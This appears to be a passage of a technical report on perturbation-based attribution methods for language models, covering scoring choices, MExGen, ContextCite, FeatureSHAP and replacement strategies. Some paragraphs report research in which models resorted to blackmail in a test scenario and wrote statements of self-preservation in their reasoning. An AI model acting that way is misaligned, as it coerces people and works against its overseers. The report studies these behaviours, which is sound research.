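For a longer answer, the analyst can save the original text $y = (y_1, \dots, y_\ell)$ and measure how probable exactly that text is after each perturbed prompt $x$:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses this average as one of its "scalarizers", functions that turn generated text into a number. Dividing by $\ell$ doesn't change the ranking of the features, since the length is fixed. Sampling adds no noise because the model generates no new text.

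The Captum software library offers the same score without the division. According to Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes*, the user can supply the answer or let the model generate one, by default with greedy decoding and at most 25 tokens. The software also returns separate scores for each output token when the method is Shapley values or leave-one-out, which removes one feature at a time. The analyst can add these scores over any stretch of the answer, because the Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values. With LIME and Kernel SHAP, the software returns scores only for the whole answer.

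It is often better to explain a short stretch of the answer, because the log-probability of the whole answer depends on its wording. For example, a model might answer, "I would refuse this application because the income is too low." If removing a sentence from the applicant's letter makes "decline" more probable than "refuse", the log-probability of this answer drops, although the decision is the same. The letter also has little effect on the probability of some tokens. After "because the income is too", the word "low" is likely whatever the applicant wrote.

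### A new answer compared with the original

The analyst can also let the model answer each perturbed prompt afresh and measure how similar the new text is to the old. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested several measures of this kind:

- The cosine similarity between the two texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning.
- BERTScore, which matches the individual tokens of the two texts by their embeddings.
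- BARTScore, the log-probability that a second model would write the original answer when given the new one.
- The log-odds, according to a model trained to recognise entailment, that the new answer follows from the original.

They compared the resulting feature rankings on news summaries and on questions about a paragraph of text. The log-probability of the fixed answer gave clearly different rankings from the text-only measures, of which BERTScore came closest. They recommend log-probabilities where the model provides them, because the rankings based on log-probability also performed well on every score used to test them.

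In their user study, by contrast, significantly more of the 88 machine learning practitioners thought that the BERTScore version explained the model better. This is evidence of plausibility, the degree to which importance scores agree with what people find convincing. The participants had no way to observe faithfulness, the degree to which the scores describe what drives the model's output.

A low similarity score indicates that the answer changed, but not whether it became more favourable to the applicant. Similarity can also miss a reversal, since "The bank should approve this loan" and "The bank should not approve this loan" share nearly all their words. Of the four measures, entailment is the best suited to detecting such a reversal.

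### A label

If only the decision matters, a program can extract it from each new answer by searching for a keyword or asking a second language model to classify the text. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models resort to blackmail, and used a judge model to sort the responses into six categories, from explicit blackmail to acceptance.

A label is easy to interpret but coarse. Under greedy decoding, a sentence that lowers the probability of approval from 0.95 to 0.55 leaves the label unchanged and gets a score of zero. Sampling many answers per prompt gives an approval rate instead of a single label, but requires many more calls.

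The judge can be wrong too. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) used a judge to detect whether a model's reasoning mentioned a hint in the prompt. It agreed with their own annotations 80% of the time, but only 36% of the texts it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the texts that did. Overall agreement can be high despite such errors when most texts belong to one class, so the analyst should check the judge separately on each label.

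### What the provider has to supply

| Explained score | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|
| Logit of one token | The model itself, or a service that returns raw logits |
| Probability or log-probability of one token | Log-probabilities that include this token |
| Log-probability of a fixed answer | Log-probabilities for text that the analyst supplies |
| Similarity to the original answer | Generated text and a way to compare texts |
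| Label | Generated text and a rule or judge model |

Some services return log-probabilities only for the tokens the model has just generated and a few alternatives. This is enough to score "Yes" and "No" as long as both are among the returned tokens, but not to score a fixed answer of thirty words. After a perturbation the model may write a different sentence, and the service then returns probabilities for that sentence instead of the fixed answer.

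Access has also become less reliable. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for Google's Gemini models on Vertex AI in July 2025, but they have since disappeared from the newer models. J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*) and was told that it is intended for all 3.X models. At OpenAI, access seems to depend on the reasoning setting. A user in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reports getting the top 20 log-probabilities from GPT-5.4 with reasoning effort set to "none". According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna still have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. Claude provides no log-probabilities, according to Mindful Modeler.

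### Scoring a closed model's answer with an open model

*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) proposes a way around this. The method calls the closed model only once, to answer the original prompt. A smaller open model then computes the probability of that answer under many masked versions of the prompt, and a weighted linear regression, as in LIME, turns the changes in probability into importance scores. Scoring a fixed answer also avoids the noise of regenerated text, which can change completely after a small perturbation. The final scores are absolute values that add up to 1, so they don't show whether a feature made the answer more or less likely.

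Picov and Goru tested RoPE-LIME on 50 short quiz questions, marking the five most influential words in each by hand beforehand. Qwen-8B scored GPT-4o-mini's answers. The comparison method, gSMILE, sends every perturbed prompt to GPT-4o-mini and compares the generated texts. With 60 perturbations each, RoPE-LIME reached a mean ROC-AUC of 0.56 and gSMILE 0.43, where 0.5 is chance. On questions about several documents, they checked the scores against annotated supporting sentences. For questions with nine to eleven sentences, RoPE-LIME had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.46, against 0.27 for leave-one-out. However, 0.46 is the best result from many sampling settings they tried on the same questions, while leave-one-out had no settings to tune.

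Neither test shows whether the open model responds to the prompt as the closed one does, which is the main doubt about the method. The scores measure how Qwen's probability for a given text depends on the prompt, but GPT-4o-mini may have written the text for other reasons. Agreement with hand-marked words is again evidence of plausibility. An analyst who uses a substitute model should at least remove the top-ranked sentences from a few prompts and send the shortened prompts to the closed model to see whether its answer changes.

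### The Attribution Contract

Even with full access to a model, "Why did it write this?" has several meanings. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, proposes that every set of importance scores should come with a specification of five elements, whose initials spell SCOPE:

- **S**, the score, such as a logit or log-probability.
- **C**, the conditioning, meaning whatever the analysis keeps fixed.
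- **O**, the output that needs explaining, such as one token or a whole answer.
- **P**, the process that generates the text. Most language models write from left to right, but diffusion models refine a whole sequence in stages.
- **E**, the eligible features, meaning the parts of the input that can receive importance scores.

In Nguyen's example, the prompt is *Translate to French: "The dog is black."* and the model writes "Le chien est noir." Three different contracts apply to it:

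| Contract | Output | Kept fixed | Eligible features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | "noir" | Nothing | The prompt and "Le chien est" |
| Prompt-conditioned | "noir" | "Le chien est" | The prompt |
| Span-level | "Le chien est noir" | The French sentence | The prompt |

Under the local contract, most of the importance goes to the generated prefix "Le chien est", because these words make an adjective likely, whereas under the prompt-conditioned contract it goes to "black". Both results are correct, but only the second helps someone who wants to know which word of the prompt "noir" translates.

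Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" to describe mistaking the first result for the second. Suppose a model's summary of a report contains an invented fact, and the importance scores for that fact fall mainly on the summary's preceding words. The report may still have played a part, because importance was divided between the report and those words, and a passage in the report may have led the model to write them. To find such a passage, the analyst has to make only the report eligible to receive importance.

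Keeping the answer fixed measures how the prompt supports that particular text, whereas regenerating it after each perturbation measures how the prompt changes what the model writes.

### Which of Nguyen's results apply to perturbation

Nguyen measured how much these choices matter with 120 questions from Natural Questions Open, a public question-answering dataset. The model, OLMoE-1B-7B, answered each in at most 16 tokens. Under the local contract, the generated prefix received 29% of the total importance and the question 25%. The system prompt received 10%, and the remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, largely to the marker at the start of the text. Changing one element of the contract at a time reordered the prompt tokens considerably:

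| Change | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit to log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit to probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability to probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Generated prefix eligible to prefix fixed | 0.63 | 0.56 |

All these figures come from Integrated Gradients, which is not a perturbation method in this report's sense. It moves the token embeddings in small steps from zero to their real values and adds up the gradient of the model's output along the way. Most points on this path correspond to no actual text. The resulting token scores should add up to the total change in the output, but on OLMoE their sum was far off. In a separate test with 60 questions, the median error was 47% of the change at 200 steps. It fell to 17% when Nguyen froze the model's choice of which internal sub-networks process each token. The token rankings still beat random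 ones in most of Nguyen's deletion and insertion tests. Shapley values computed from complete runs of the model do add up to the total change.

The percentages therefore don't transfer, and whether the reordering transfers depends on the method. With leave-one-out, two of the four correlations would be exactly 1. Every feature's effect is measured from the same original score, and the logarithm preserves order, so the feature whose removal lowers the probability most also lowers the log-probability most. Fixing the prefix doesn't change the ranking either, because leave-one-out already keeps the prefix in place when it removes a prompt word. The logit can still give a different ranking, because removing a word also changes the logits of competing tokens.

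Shapley values average over many combinations of features, and there the order can change. Take three words, A, B and C, and a model whose output has these probabilities:

| Words present | Probability |
|---|---|
| A | 0.01 |
| B | 0.10 |
| A and C | 0.80 |
| B and C | 0.50 |

The difference between the Shapley values of A and B is the average of the gap without C and the gap with C. In probabilities, this is $\tfrac12(-0.09 + 0.30) = 0.105$, so A ranks above B. In log-probabilities, it is $\tfrac12(\ln 0.1 + \ln 1.6) \approx -0.92$, so B ranks above A. Shapley values for the prompt can also change when the prefix becomes eligible, because the average then includes texts with parts of the prefix missing. We can't tell from Nguyen's experiments how large these shifts are in practice, but anyone who publishes Shapley values for generated text should state which score they used and how they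 treated the prefix.

### Models that write out their reasoning

Many models write a chain of reasoning before they answer, and this text becomes part of the generated prefix. The reasoning can be very long; in one set of mathematics problems discussed below, the average response had 4,208 tokens. The log-probability of the whole response would mostly measure the wording of the reasoning, so the analyst should score only the final answer. The analyst must also decide what to do with the reasoning when the prompt changes.

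If the model writes new reasoning for the changed prompt, the change in the answer is the total effect. If the analyst instead inserts the old reasoning after the changed prompt, the change in the answer is the direct effect, the part that doesn't pass through the written reasoning. Suppose a model approves a loan with probability 0.70, and the analyst deletes a sentence about the applicant's steady job. The probability falls to 0.40 with new reasoning, a total effect of 0.30, but only to 0.65 with the old reasoning, a direct effect of 0.05. An analyst who reported the direct effect as "the importance of the sentence" would understate the total effect by a factor of six.

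The remaining 0.25 passes through the reasoning. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) uses the same subtraction for the decisions of AI agents: it computes the direct effect of one step with all later steps fixed as they originally happened, and attributes the rest of the total effect to those later steps. It is also possible to measure the indirect effect separately, by combining the original prompt with the new reasoning. Suppose this gives 0.50:

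| | Old reasoning | New reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Original letter | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Letter without the sentence | 0.65 | 0.40 |

The indirect effect is now 0.20 rather than 0.25. The missing 0.05 is an interaction between the letter and the reasoning. *Challenges in Statistics*, which traces these definitions to work by Robins and Greenland in 1992 and Pearl in 2001, notes that direct and indirect effects can add up to the total. To do so, they must be measured in a single order of changes. Here, changing the reasoning first gives 0.20, and then changing the letter gives 0.10. Averaging each effect over the two possible orders gives Shapley values of 0.075 for the letter and 0.225 for the reasoning.

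Keeping the old reasoning can give the model a contradictory input, as with the impossible loan rows, because the reasoning may mention the steady job that was removed from the letter. This approach also works only with models that accept inserted reasoning.

Zaman and Srivastava measured the direct and indirect effects of hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", placed before multiple-choice questions. They studied reasoning that does not mention the hint, an omission that other researchers had taken as a sign that the reasoning is a pretence. In three small models, the reasoning written with the professor's hint raised the probability of the hinted answer even after they had removed the hint. Which effect was larger varied with the model and the kind of hint. In Gemma-3-4B, the direct effect was significantly larger on two of the three datasets, while in Llama-3-8B the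 indirect effect was larger on two. The direct effect was generally larger when metadata in the prompt gave the answer away, and the indirect effect when the hint was a pattern of black squares beside the answers. Their judge often failed to recognise mentions of the hint, so some of the reasoning they studied may have mentioned it.

Macar and colleagues tracked such an influence sentence by sentence. They used 40 questions on which a hint had raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they copied the first sentence of the reasoning produced with the hint into a prompt without the hint, then the first two sentences, and so on, and sampled 100 continuations each time. The rate of the hinted answer usually climbed gradually, with no single sentence responsible.

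They also asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview job candidates whose résumés differed only in the name. In a regression, the kinds of sentences that appeared in the reasoning accounted for 77.5% of the difference in its answers between Black women's and White men's names, averaged over eight résumés. This is weaker evidence than the transplanted reasoning, because the sentences may accompany the decision without causing it.

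### Resampling single sentences

A sentence of the reasoning can also be a feature. Deleting it and leaving the rest unchanged would underestimate its influence, because later sentences were written with it in view. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, instead keep everything before sentence $S_i$ and let the model write a replacement $T_i$ and all that follows. They do this 100 times and discard the runs in which $T_i$ means nearly the same as $S_i$. The importance of the sentence is the difference between the final answers in the remaining runs, $A'$, and those in runs that keep the sentence, $A$:

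$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A)\,\big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. It measures the size of a change but not its direction.

Bogdan and colleagues applied this to a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, using one correct and one incorrect response to each of ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Sentences in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the most influence on the answer. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately, ranked calculations higher instead. The difference makes sense because a calculation may be necessary for the answer but follow almost automatically from an earlier plan.

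One problem was to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first calculated 20, from five hexadecimal digits of four bits each, which overlooks the leading zero in the binary form of 6. In sentence 13, it set out to convert the number to decimal first, which eventually led to the correct answer, 19. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence, but forced answers did not, since the model had not yet done the calculation.

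Responses average 144 sentences, so the method takes about 14,000 continuations to explain one response. It can also underestimate the importance of a sentence if the model repeats the idea later. Macar and colleagues therefore resample until the idea no longer reappears. In their blackmail scenario, statements of self-preservation disappeared after one to four rounds and had almost no effect on the decision, while plans had a larger effect.

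They also compared resampled sentences with handwritten ones that express the same kind of thought, such as doubt or an ethical concern. Handwritten sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail, but some resampled ones eliminated it. The difference may be partly due to content, because a sentence the model writes for the situation can be more specific than a prepared one. Whatever the cause, a handwritten edit that has no effect is poor evidence that the model's reasoning doesn't affect its output.

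## Dividing text into features and limiting the number of queries

In a loan table, each column is a feature. A letter from the applicant has no columns, and word positions are a poor substitute because adding "Dear Sir" at the top moves every later word two places along, and one letter may have 80 words and the next 800. The model's tokens are no better, because a token can be only part of a word. If "unreliable" is split into the tokens "un" and "reliable", deleting the first one reverses the meaning.

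The analyst therefore has to choose the units. This choice determines what the scores can mean and how many times the model has to run.

### What each unit can answer

| Unit | A question it can answer | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Does the answer depend on one digit or symbol? | Fragments of words mean little to a reader |
| Word | Would the answer change without "temporary"? | There are hundreds of them, and deletions often break the grammar |
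| Phrase | Does "since last March" matter? | The boundaries depend on a parser |
| Sentence | Which statement in the letter counted against the applicant? | One sentence can contain two opposing claims |
| Paragraph or document | Which of five reports does the answer rest on? | Too coarse for checking a single fact |
| Task-specific segment | Did the requirement to ignore upper and lower case affect the generated code? | Somebody has to define the segments |

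Scores for small units don't necessarily add up to the scores of larger ones. Suppose a model approves a loan only if three particular words are present, two in the first sentence and one in the second. With words as the features, each has a Shapley value of 1/3, so the two in the first sentence total 2/3. With sentences as the features, each sentence gets 1/2. Both results are correct, but they divide the credit among different features. Leave-one-out scores don't necessarily add up either. In "I am unemployed and have no job", deleting either half may change the output little, while deleting the whole sentence changes it a lot.

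### Counting the calls

Computing exact Shapley values for twenty features takes $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ model calls, one for each subset. Sampling random orderings of the features, as SHAP's permutation explainer does, requires far fewer calls.

Suppose a prompt has 600 words, in 30 sentences of 20 words each. Adding the words one at a time in a given order produces 601 texts, from the empty text to the complete prompt. All orderings share the first and last texts, so ten orderings take $10 \times 599 + 2 = 5{,}992$ calls.

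| Method | Features | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| All subsets | 600 words | about $4 \times 10^{180}$ |
| All subsets | 30 sentences | 1,073,741,824 |
| Ten random orderings | 600 words | 5,992 |
| Ten random orderings | 30 sentences | 292 |
| Leave-one-out | 600 words | 601 |
| Leave-one-out | 30 sentences | 31 |
| Leave-one-out, coarse to fine | 30 sentences, then 60 words | 91 |

The last row shows a two-stage search. It takes one call for the original prompt, 30 calls that each remove one sentence, and 60 calls that each remove one word from one of the three sentences with the largest effects. At two seconds per call, this takes about three minutes, compared with more than three hours for the ten orderings of words.

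The search accounts for only part of this reduction in calls. Replacing the ten orderings with leave-one-out reduces 5,992 calls to 601, but it measures each word's effect only when all the other words are present. Searching from coarse to fine then reduces 601 to 91. If the explained score requires several sampled answers per prompt, all these counts grow by the same factor.

### What a coarse-to-fine search can miss

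The second stage searches only within the sentences that the first stage ranked highest. Suppose the letter gives the applicant's salary in sentence 4 and again in sentence 22. Removing either sentence leaves the other in place, so both scores stay near zero and the second stage skips them, even if the model's decision depends on the salary.

Opposite effects within a sentence can cancel, so "I lost my job in March but started a better-paid one in April" may score close to zero even though each half has a large effect. A limit of three sentences excludes the fourth-ranked sentence even when its effect is almost as large as the third's.

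The analyst can partly check the search with one extra call that removes all 27 low-ranked sentences together. If the score barely changes, the search probably missed little. If it falls much more than the 27 separate effects combined, some of those sentences matter jointly, and the analyst needs a method that removes several at a time.

### MExGen

Monteiro Paes and colleagues developed their scalarizers as part of a larger method, MExGen (Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models), which uses a coarse-to-fine search to explain summaries and answers about a supplied text. It works in four steps:

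1. The program splits the text into sentences. It leaves out parts that the user doesn't want to score, such as punctuation, the system prompt and, in question answering, the question itself.
2. It scores the sentences by deleting them, then rescales the scores so that the lowest is −1 and the highest is 1.
3. It selects the sentences that are among the $k$ highest and also reach a threshold. For summaries by the smallest model, $k$ was 3 and the threshold about 1/3. For summaries by larger models, the program took the top quarter of the sentences without a threshold, and for questions only the top sentence.
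4. It divides the selected sentences into phrases (for summaries) or words (for questions), keeps the other sentences whole, and scores this mixed set of units.

The phrases come from a parse tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. A branch of up to ten words becomes a phrase, and the program divides longer branches. It then merges some of the fragments, for example joining "to" with "the store".

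In the third step, a sentence that made the original answer less likely gets a low score, so the program will rarely divide it. For a refused loan, the search would examine the wording of the sentences that made refusal more likely, but not of those that most reduced its likelihood. Ranking sentences by the absolute size of their effect would correct this. The rescaling also gives one sentence a score of 1 even when no sentence has a noticeable effect.

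MExGen can compute the scores by leave-one-out or by either of two methods that delete several units at once. The first, C-LIME, is a constrained version of LIME. LIME draws thousands of perturbed copies even for a short text, and may delete almost all of the text in a copy. C-LIME draws five to ten copies per unit and deletes at most two or three units in each. In the regression, it gives the same total weight to each group of copies with the same number of deletions, and it fits a coefficient for every unit without LIME's complexity penalty.

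The second, L-SHAP, computes Shapley values within a small neighbourhood. For unit $s$, let $N_s$ be the units at most $M$ places away, and let $S(x^{(A)})$ be the explained score after deleting the units in $A$. The importance score is

$$\xi_s = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{A \subseteq N_s,\ |A| \le K}\binom{|N_s|}{|A|}^{-1}\left[S\big(x^{(A)}\big) - S\big(x^{(A \cup \{s\})}\big)\right]$$

The bracketed term is the drop caused by deleting $s$ when the units in $A$ are already deleted, and $K$ limits how many neighbours can be deleted. With $M = K = 2$, 30 sentences require 249 different prompts, about as many as the 300 that C-LIME requires at ten per sentence. L-SHAP never deletes sentences 4 and 22 together, so it can't detect the repeated salary either.

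For the larger models, Monteiro Paes and colleagues reduced the number of calls by using leave-one-out for the sentences and the two methods that require more calls only for the mixed units. In the 30-sentence example, the program would divide eight sentences. If each has four phrases, this leaves 54 units, and C-LIME at five prompts per unit brings the total to about 300 calls.

### How well MExGen ranked the units

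To test the rankings, Monteiro Paes and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked units first, until a fifth of the text was gone, and recorded how far the score fell. The area under the resulting curve is larger when the ranking puts influential text first. They compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, a method in the SHAP library that divides a text into spans of tokens and gives every token in a span the same score. PartitionSHAP had at least as many calls as MExGen. The explained score differs between models, so the areas are comparable only within a row:

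| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum summaries, DistilBART | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| XSum summaries, Flan-UL2 | 17.2 | 17.4 | 16.7 | 13.7 |
| XSum summaries, Llama-3-8B | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, DistilBART | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
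| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Llama-3-8B | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| SQuAD questions, Flan-T5-Large | 62.7 | 61.1 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| SQuAD questions, Llama-3-8B | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

All three versions of MExGen beat PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight rows. Leave-one-out, which is the simplest version and needs the least computation, reached 90% to 100% of the best version's area in every row.

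The test suits MExGen, which computes its scores from small deletions, better than PartitionSHAP, which deletes larger spans. PartitionSHAP also uses different units, so we can't use the table to separate the effect of the units from that of the scoring method. Monteiro Paes and colleagues separated these effects in another comparison by giving Captum's version of LIME the same units and number of calls as C-LIME. C-LIME ranked the units clearly better. They could run this comparison only for DistilBART on XSum, but the result supports using small deletions when few calls are allowed.

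An alternative that takes only one extra call is to prompt the model to rank numbered parts of the text by how much they mattered. On CNN/Daily Mail, DeepSeek-V3's rankings for its own summaries had an area of 13.5, close to C-LIME's 14.1. Granite-3.3-8B's rankings did much worse, with 7.1 against 17.3 when the explained score was log-probability.

In the study with 88 practitioners, 56% preferred the mixed units and 44% preferred sentences alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The participants rated C-LIME as more faithful than L-SHAP, although the two had performed almost equally in the deletion test. Their ratings of C-LIME and PartitionSHAP did not differ significantly, although the study used DistilBART's XSum summaries, for which the areas were 13.6 and 9.4. People apparently can't tell from highlighted text which ranking is better.

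### ContextCite

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, deletes about half of the units at a time. Its features are normally the sentences of the context, meaning the documents that the model receives along with a question. The program keeps each sentence with a probability of one half and computes the probability $p$ of the original answer given the remaining text. After $m$ random selections, it fits a linear model:

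$$\min_{b,\,w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} - b - \sum_j w_j z_{ij}\right)^2 + \lambda\sum_j |w_j|$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 if selection $i$ includes sentence $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the sentence's importance score. The penalty $\lambda$ makes the fit sparse by setting most of the scores to exactly zero.

A sparse fit can need fewer calls than there are sentences. Suppose one sentence out of 30 decides the answer, so that $p$ is high whenever it is present and low whenever it is absent. After ten random selections, each other sentence has a 1 in 1,024 chance of having been present in exactly the same prompts as the decisive one, and the chance that at least one of the 29 matches is below 3%. So ten calls are nearly always enough to find the decisive sentence, whereas leave-one-out takes 31. The advantage shrinks as more sentences contribute, and the sparsity penalty can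 then set small effects to zero.

Large deletions also reveal repeated information. If the salary appears in two sentences and either one is enough to preserve the answer, leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. ContextCite removes both in a quarter of its prompts, so without the penalty, a linear fit over all selections would assign half of the full effect to each. However, removing half of the sentences may produce prompts that are very different from the model's usual input.

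Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that ContextCite works at a single level chosen in advance and needs log-probabilities, but they did not test it against MExGen. The two approaches could easily complement each other, with a sparse fit used to choose the sentences and leave-one-out used to examine the words inside them.

### FeatureSHAP and TokenSHAP

Some text is better divided by content than by grammar. A request for a computer program, for example, consists of requirements, each of which can take up half a sentence or several sentences. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen et al., 2026) uses segments like these as the features in FeatureSHAP, which estimates Shapley values for code generation and code summarisation.

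FeatureSHAP builds on TokenSHAP, by Horovicz and colleagues, which treats every token of the prompt as a feature. TokenSHAP deletes sampled sets of tokens, queries the model again, and measures how similar the new answer's wording is to that of the original. In an example by Vitale and colleagues, grouping 200 tokens into eight segments reduces the number of subsets from $2^{200}$ to 256.

When the input is code, a parser splits each function into its declaration and top-level statements, and always splits the same function the same way. For requests in ordinary language, GPT-4.1-mini proposes the segments after seeing a few worked examples. The program then checks that joining the segments reproduces the request exactly.

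The language model doesn't always divide the same request in the same way. Vitale and colleagues ran it ten times on each of 1,140 requests. On average, the most frequent division appeared in 86% of the runs. For at least half of the requests, all ten runs produced the same division, but for the least stable requests, the most frequent division appeared in only two runs. An analyst should therefore save one division and reuse it for every perturbation.

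They also compared the segments with 400 requests that one of them had divided by hand. They measured how often a division disagreed with the hand-made one about whether two positions a fixed distance apart belong to the same segment. The disagreement rate was 12% for the language model and 26% for a rule that cuts at the end of each sentence.

To test the importance scores, Vitale and colleagues inserted an irrelevant sentence into each prompt, such as one about zebras navigating caves. They kept only the prompts for which the model's output was exactly the same with the added sentence, so the sentence should get a score near zero. For TokenSHAP, they summed the scores of the sentence's tokens. Across four models and two tasks, the inserted sentence received on average 1.0% to 4.9% of the total importance from FeatureSHAP and 4.1% to 10.2% from TokenSHAP.

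This test is easier for FeatureSHAP than it looks. It includes only prompts whose output stayed the same when the extra sentence was inserted. Deleting the whole sentence therefore leaves the output unchanged, so leave-one-out over segments would automatically give the sentence a score of zero. FeatureSHAP ran at its lowest sampling setting, which keeps only the combinations it treats as essential and is probably close to leave-one-out. TokenSHAP can delete part of the inserted sentence, and the selection did not guarantee that the output would then stay the same. The result is a good argument for matching the units to the parts of the prompt in question, but weak evidence that the scores of the real requirements are right.

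Vitale and colleagues also surveyed 37 people from their academic network, including 18 doctoral students and seven industry professionals. Each participant rated six explanations from 1 to 5 on whether the highlighted parts were the important ones and whether the highlighting was useful. The median was 4 on both questions, but only 3 on the first question for one of the code generation examples. The participants saw no token-level highlighting for comparison, so the ratings can't show that segments are better than tokens.

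In the preprint of the same title, by Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), one participant worried that they would accept code that does the highlighted things well and overlook the rest. The preprint also acknowledges that a model may rely on parts of words or on positions that cut across the chosen segments. Segments that make sense to a programmer are easier to read, but they may not be the units that matter to the model.

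### Paying for the calls in advance

Someone who has to explain thousands of prompts can also train a separate model to predict the scores. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to identify the prompt sentences that influenced a chosen sentence of the answer. Training takes 20,000 calls to the language model, and explanations then need no further calls. For a typical prompt of 15 sentences, the paper's version of LIME takes 1,000 calls, while leave-one-out would take only 16. The network therefore saves calls after 20 prompts compared with LIME, but only after 1,250 compared with leave-one-out.

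Rezaee and colleagues tested accuracy on biographies that Llama-3.1-8B wrote from lists of facts. They regenerated each biography twice, once from the facts that a method had selected and once from all the others. They then measured how strongly each new text implied the original sentence. The difference between the two measurements should be large if the method selected the right facts:

| Method | Access to the language model | Difference |
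|---|---|---|
| LIME | Log-probabilities | 0.149 |
| LIME | Text only | 0.131 |
| Leave-one-out | Log-probabilities | 0.123 |
| Trained network | Text only | 0.108 |
| Random selection | None | −0.244 |

The network came fairly close to the other methods on this measure, but when Rezaee and colleagues compared the texts by their embeddings instead, its difference was only 0.023, against 0.301 for text-only LIME. It also needs separate training for each language model, and the versions they tested were specific to one task.

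### Choosing a unit and a budget

Leave-one-out over sentences came close to methods that needed several times as many queries in both studies that included it. It makes sense to start with this method and use the largest unit that can answer the question. Sentences are enough to find the statement behind a decision, and whole documents are enough to find the source of an answer. In a list of instructions, each requirement should be one unit. Splitting text into words is worth the extra queries only when the wording itself is in question.

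With $d$ units, the analyst can spend the calls in this order:

1. Run leave-one-out, which takes $d + 1$ calls. If the budget doesn't cover that, use larger units.
2. Divide the units with the largest effects in either direction, and spend one call on each part.
3. Remove all the low-ranked units together. If the score changes much more than their separate effects suggest, switch to random deletions of about half the units and a sparse fit, provided that log-probabilities are available.
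4. Spend five to ten calls per unit on C-LIME only if a slightly better ranking would change what someone does with the result.

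## Removing or replacing text without confusing the model

After dividing a text into units, the analyst has to decide how to remove one. In a table, the other rows supply replacement values, but a sentence has no equivalent source, so the analyst must choose what to put in the gap, if anything. This choice alone can move a word's importance score from zero to the highest in the text. MExGen and ContextCite delete the unit without replacing it.

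### What "absent" means

Suppose a classifier reads the note "The patient denies chest pain" and predicts a 0.1 risk of a heart attack. If "reports" replaces "denies", the predicted risk is 0.9. The effect of "denies" is the risk for the original note minus the risk for the altered one. All the numbers in this example are hypothetical:

| Method | Altered note | What "absent" means | Risk | Effect |
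|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The patient chest pain | The writer put no word there | 0.80 | −0.70 |
| Mask token | The patient (mask) chest pain | There is a word, but it is unknown | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| Neutral word | The patient mentions chest pain | The writer chose a vaguer word | 0.85 | −0.75 |
| Nearest neighbour | The patient denied chest pain | The writer chose a similar word | 0.10 | 0 |
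| Chosen substitute | The patient reports chest pain | The writer stated the opposite | 0.90 | −0.80 |
| Infilling | 70% "denies", 30% "reports" | A reader has to guess the word | 0.34 | −0.24 |

Deleting a word can leave text with a meaning of its own. "The patient chest pain", for example, resembles hurried shorthand for a patient who has chest pain. In other sentences, deletion leaves something nobody would write. It also moves every later word one position earlier.

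A mask token is a special symbol that models such as BERT and RoBERTa learn during pretraining to treat as a gap. Most chat models have no such symbol and process "[mask]" as ordinary text. Even for BERT, the 0.50 in the table could be arbitrary if the classifier was trained to predict heart attacks using only text without masks.

Neutral words are hard to find. "Mentions" is vaguer than "reports", but a patient who mentions chest pain probably has it. Another option is to replace a word with its nearest neighbour, the word with the most similar embedding, but this tests the model's sensitivity to wording rather than the effect of the word's absence. Words that occur in similar contexts, including opposites, also tend to have similar embeddings, so the nearest neighbour of "denies" could be "admits", which would change the effect from 0 to about −0.80.

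### Words that the context predicts

Infilling uses a language model to write natural replacements for a word. The analyst hides the word, samples several replacements, and averages the classifier's predictions over them. In the example, the average risk is $0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.34$, so the effect is $0.1 - 0.34 = -0.24$.

This is less than a third of the effect of substituting "reports", although the classifier is the same. The reason is that 70% of the "replacements" are the original word. If the infilling model restores the original word with probability $q$, then

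$$\text{infilling effect} = (1-q) \times \text{average effect of a real change},$$

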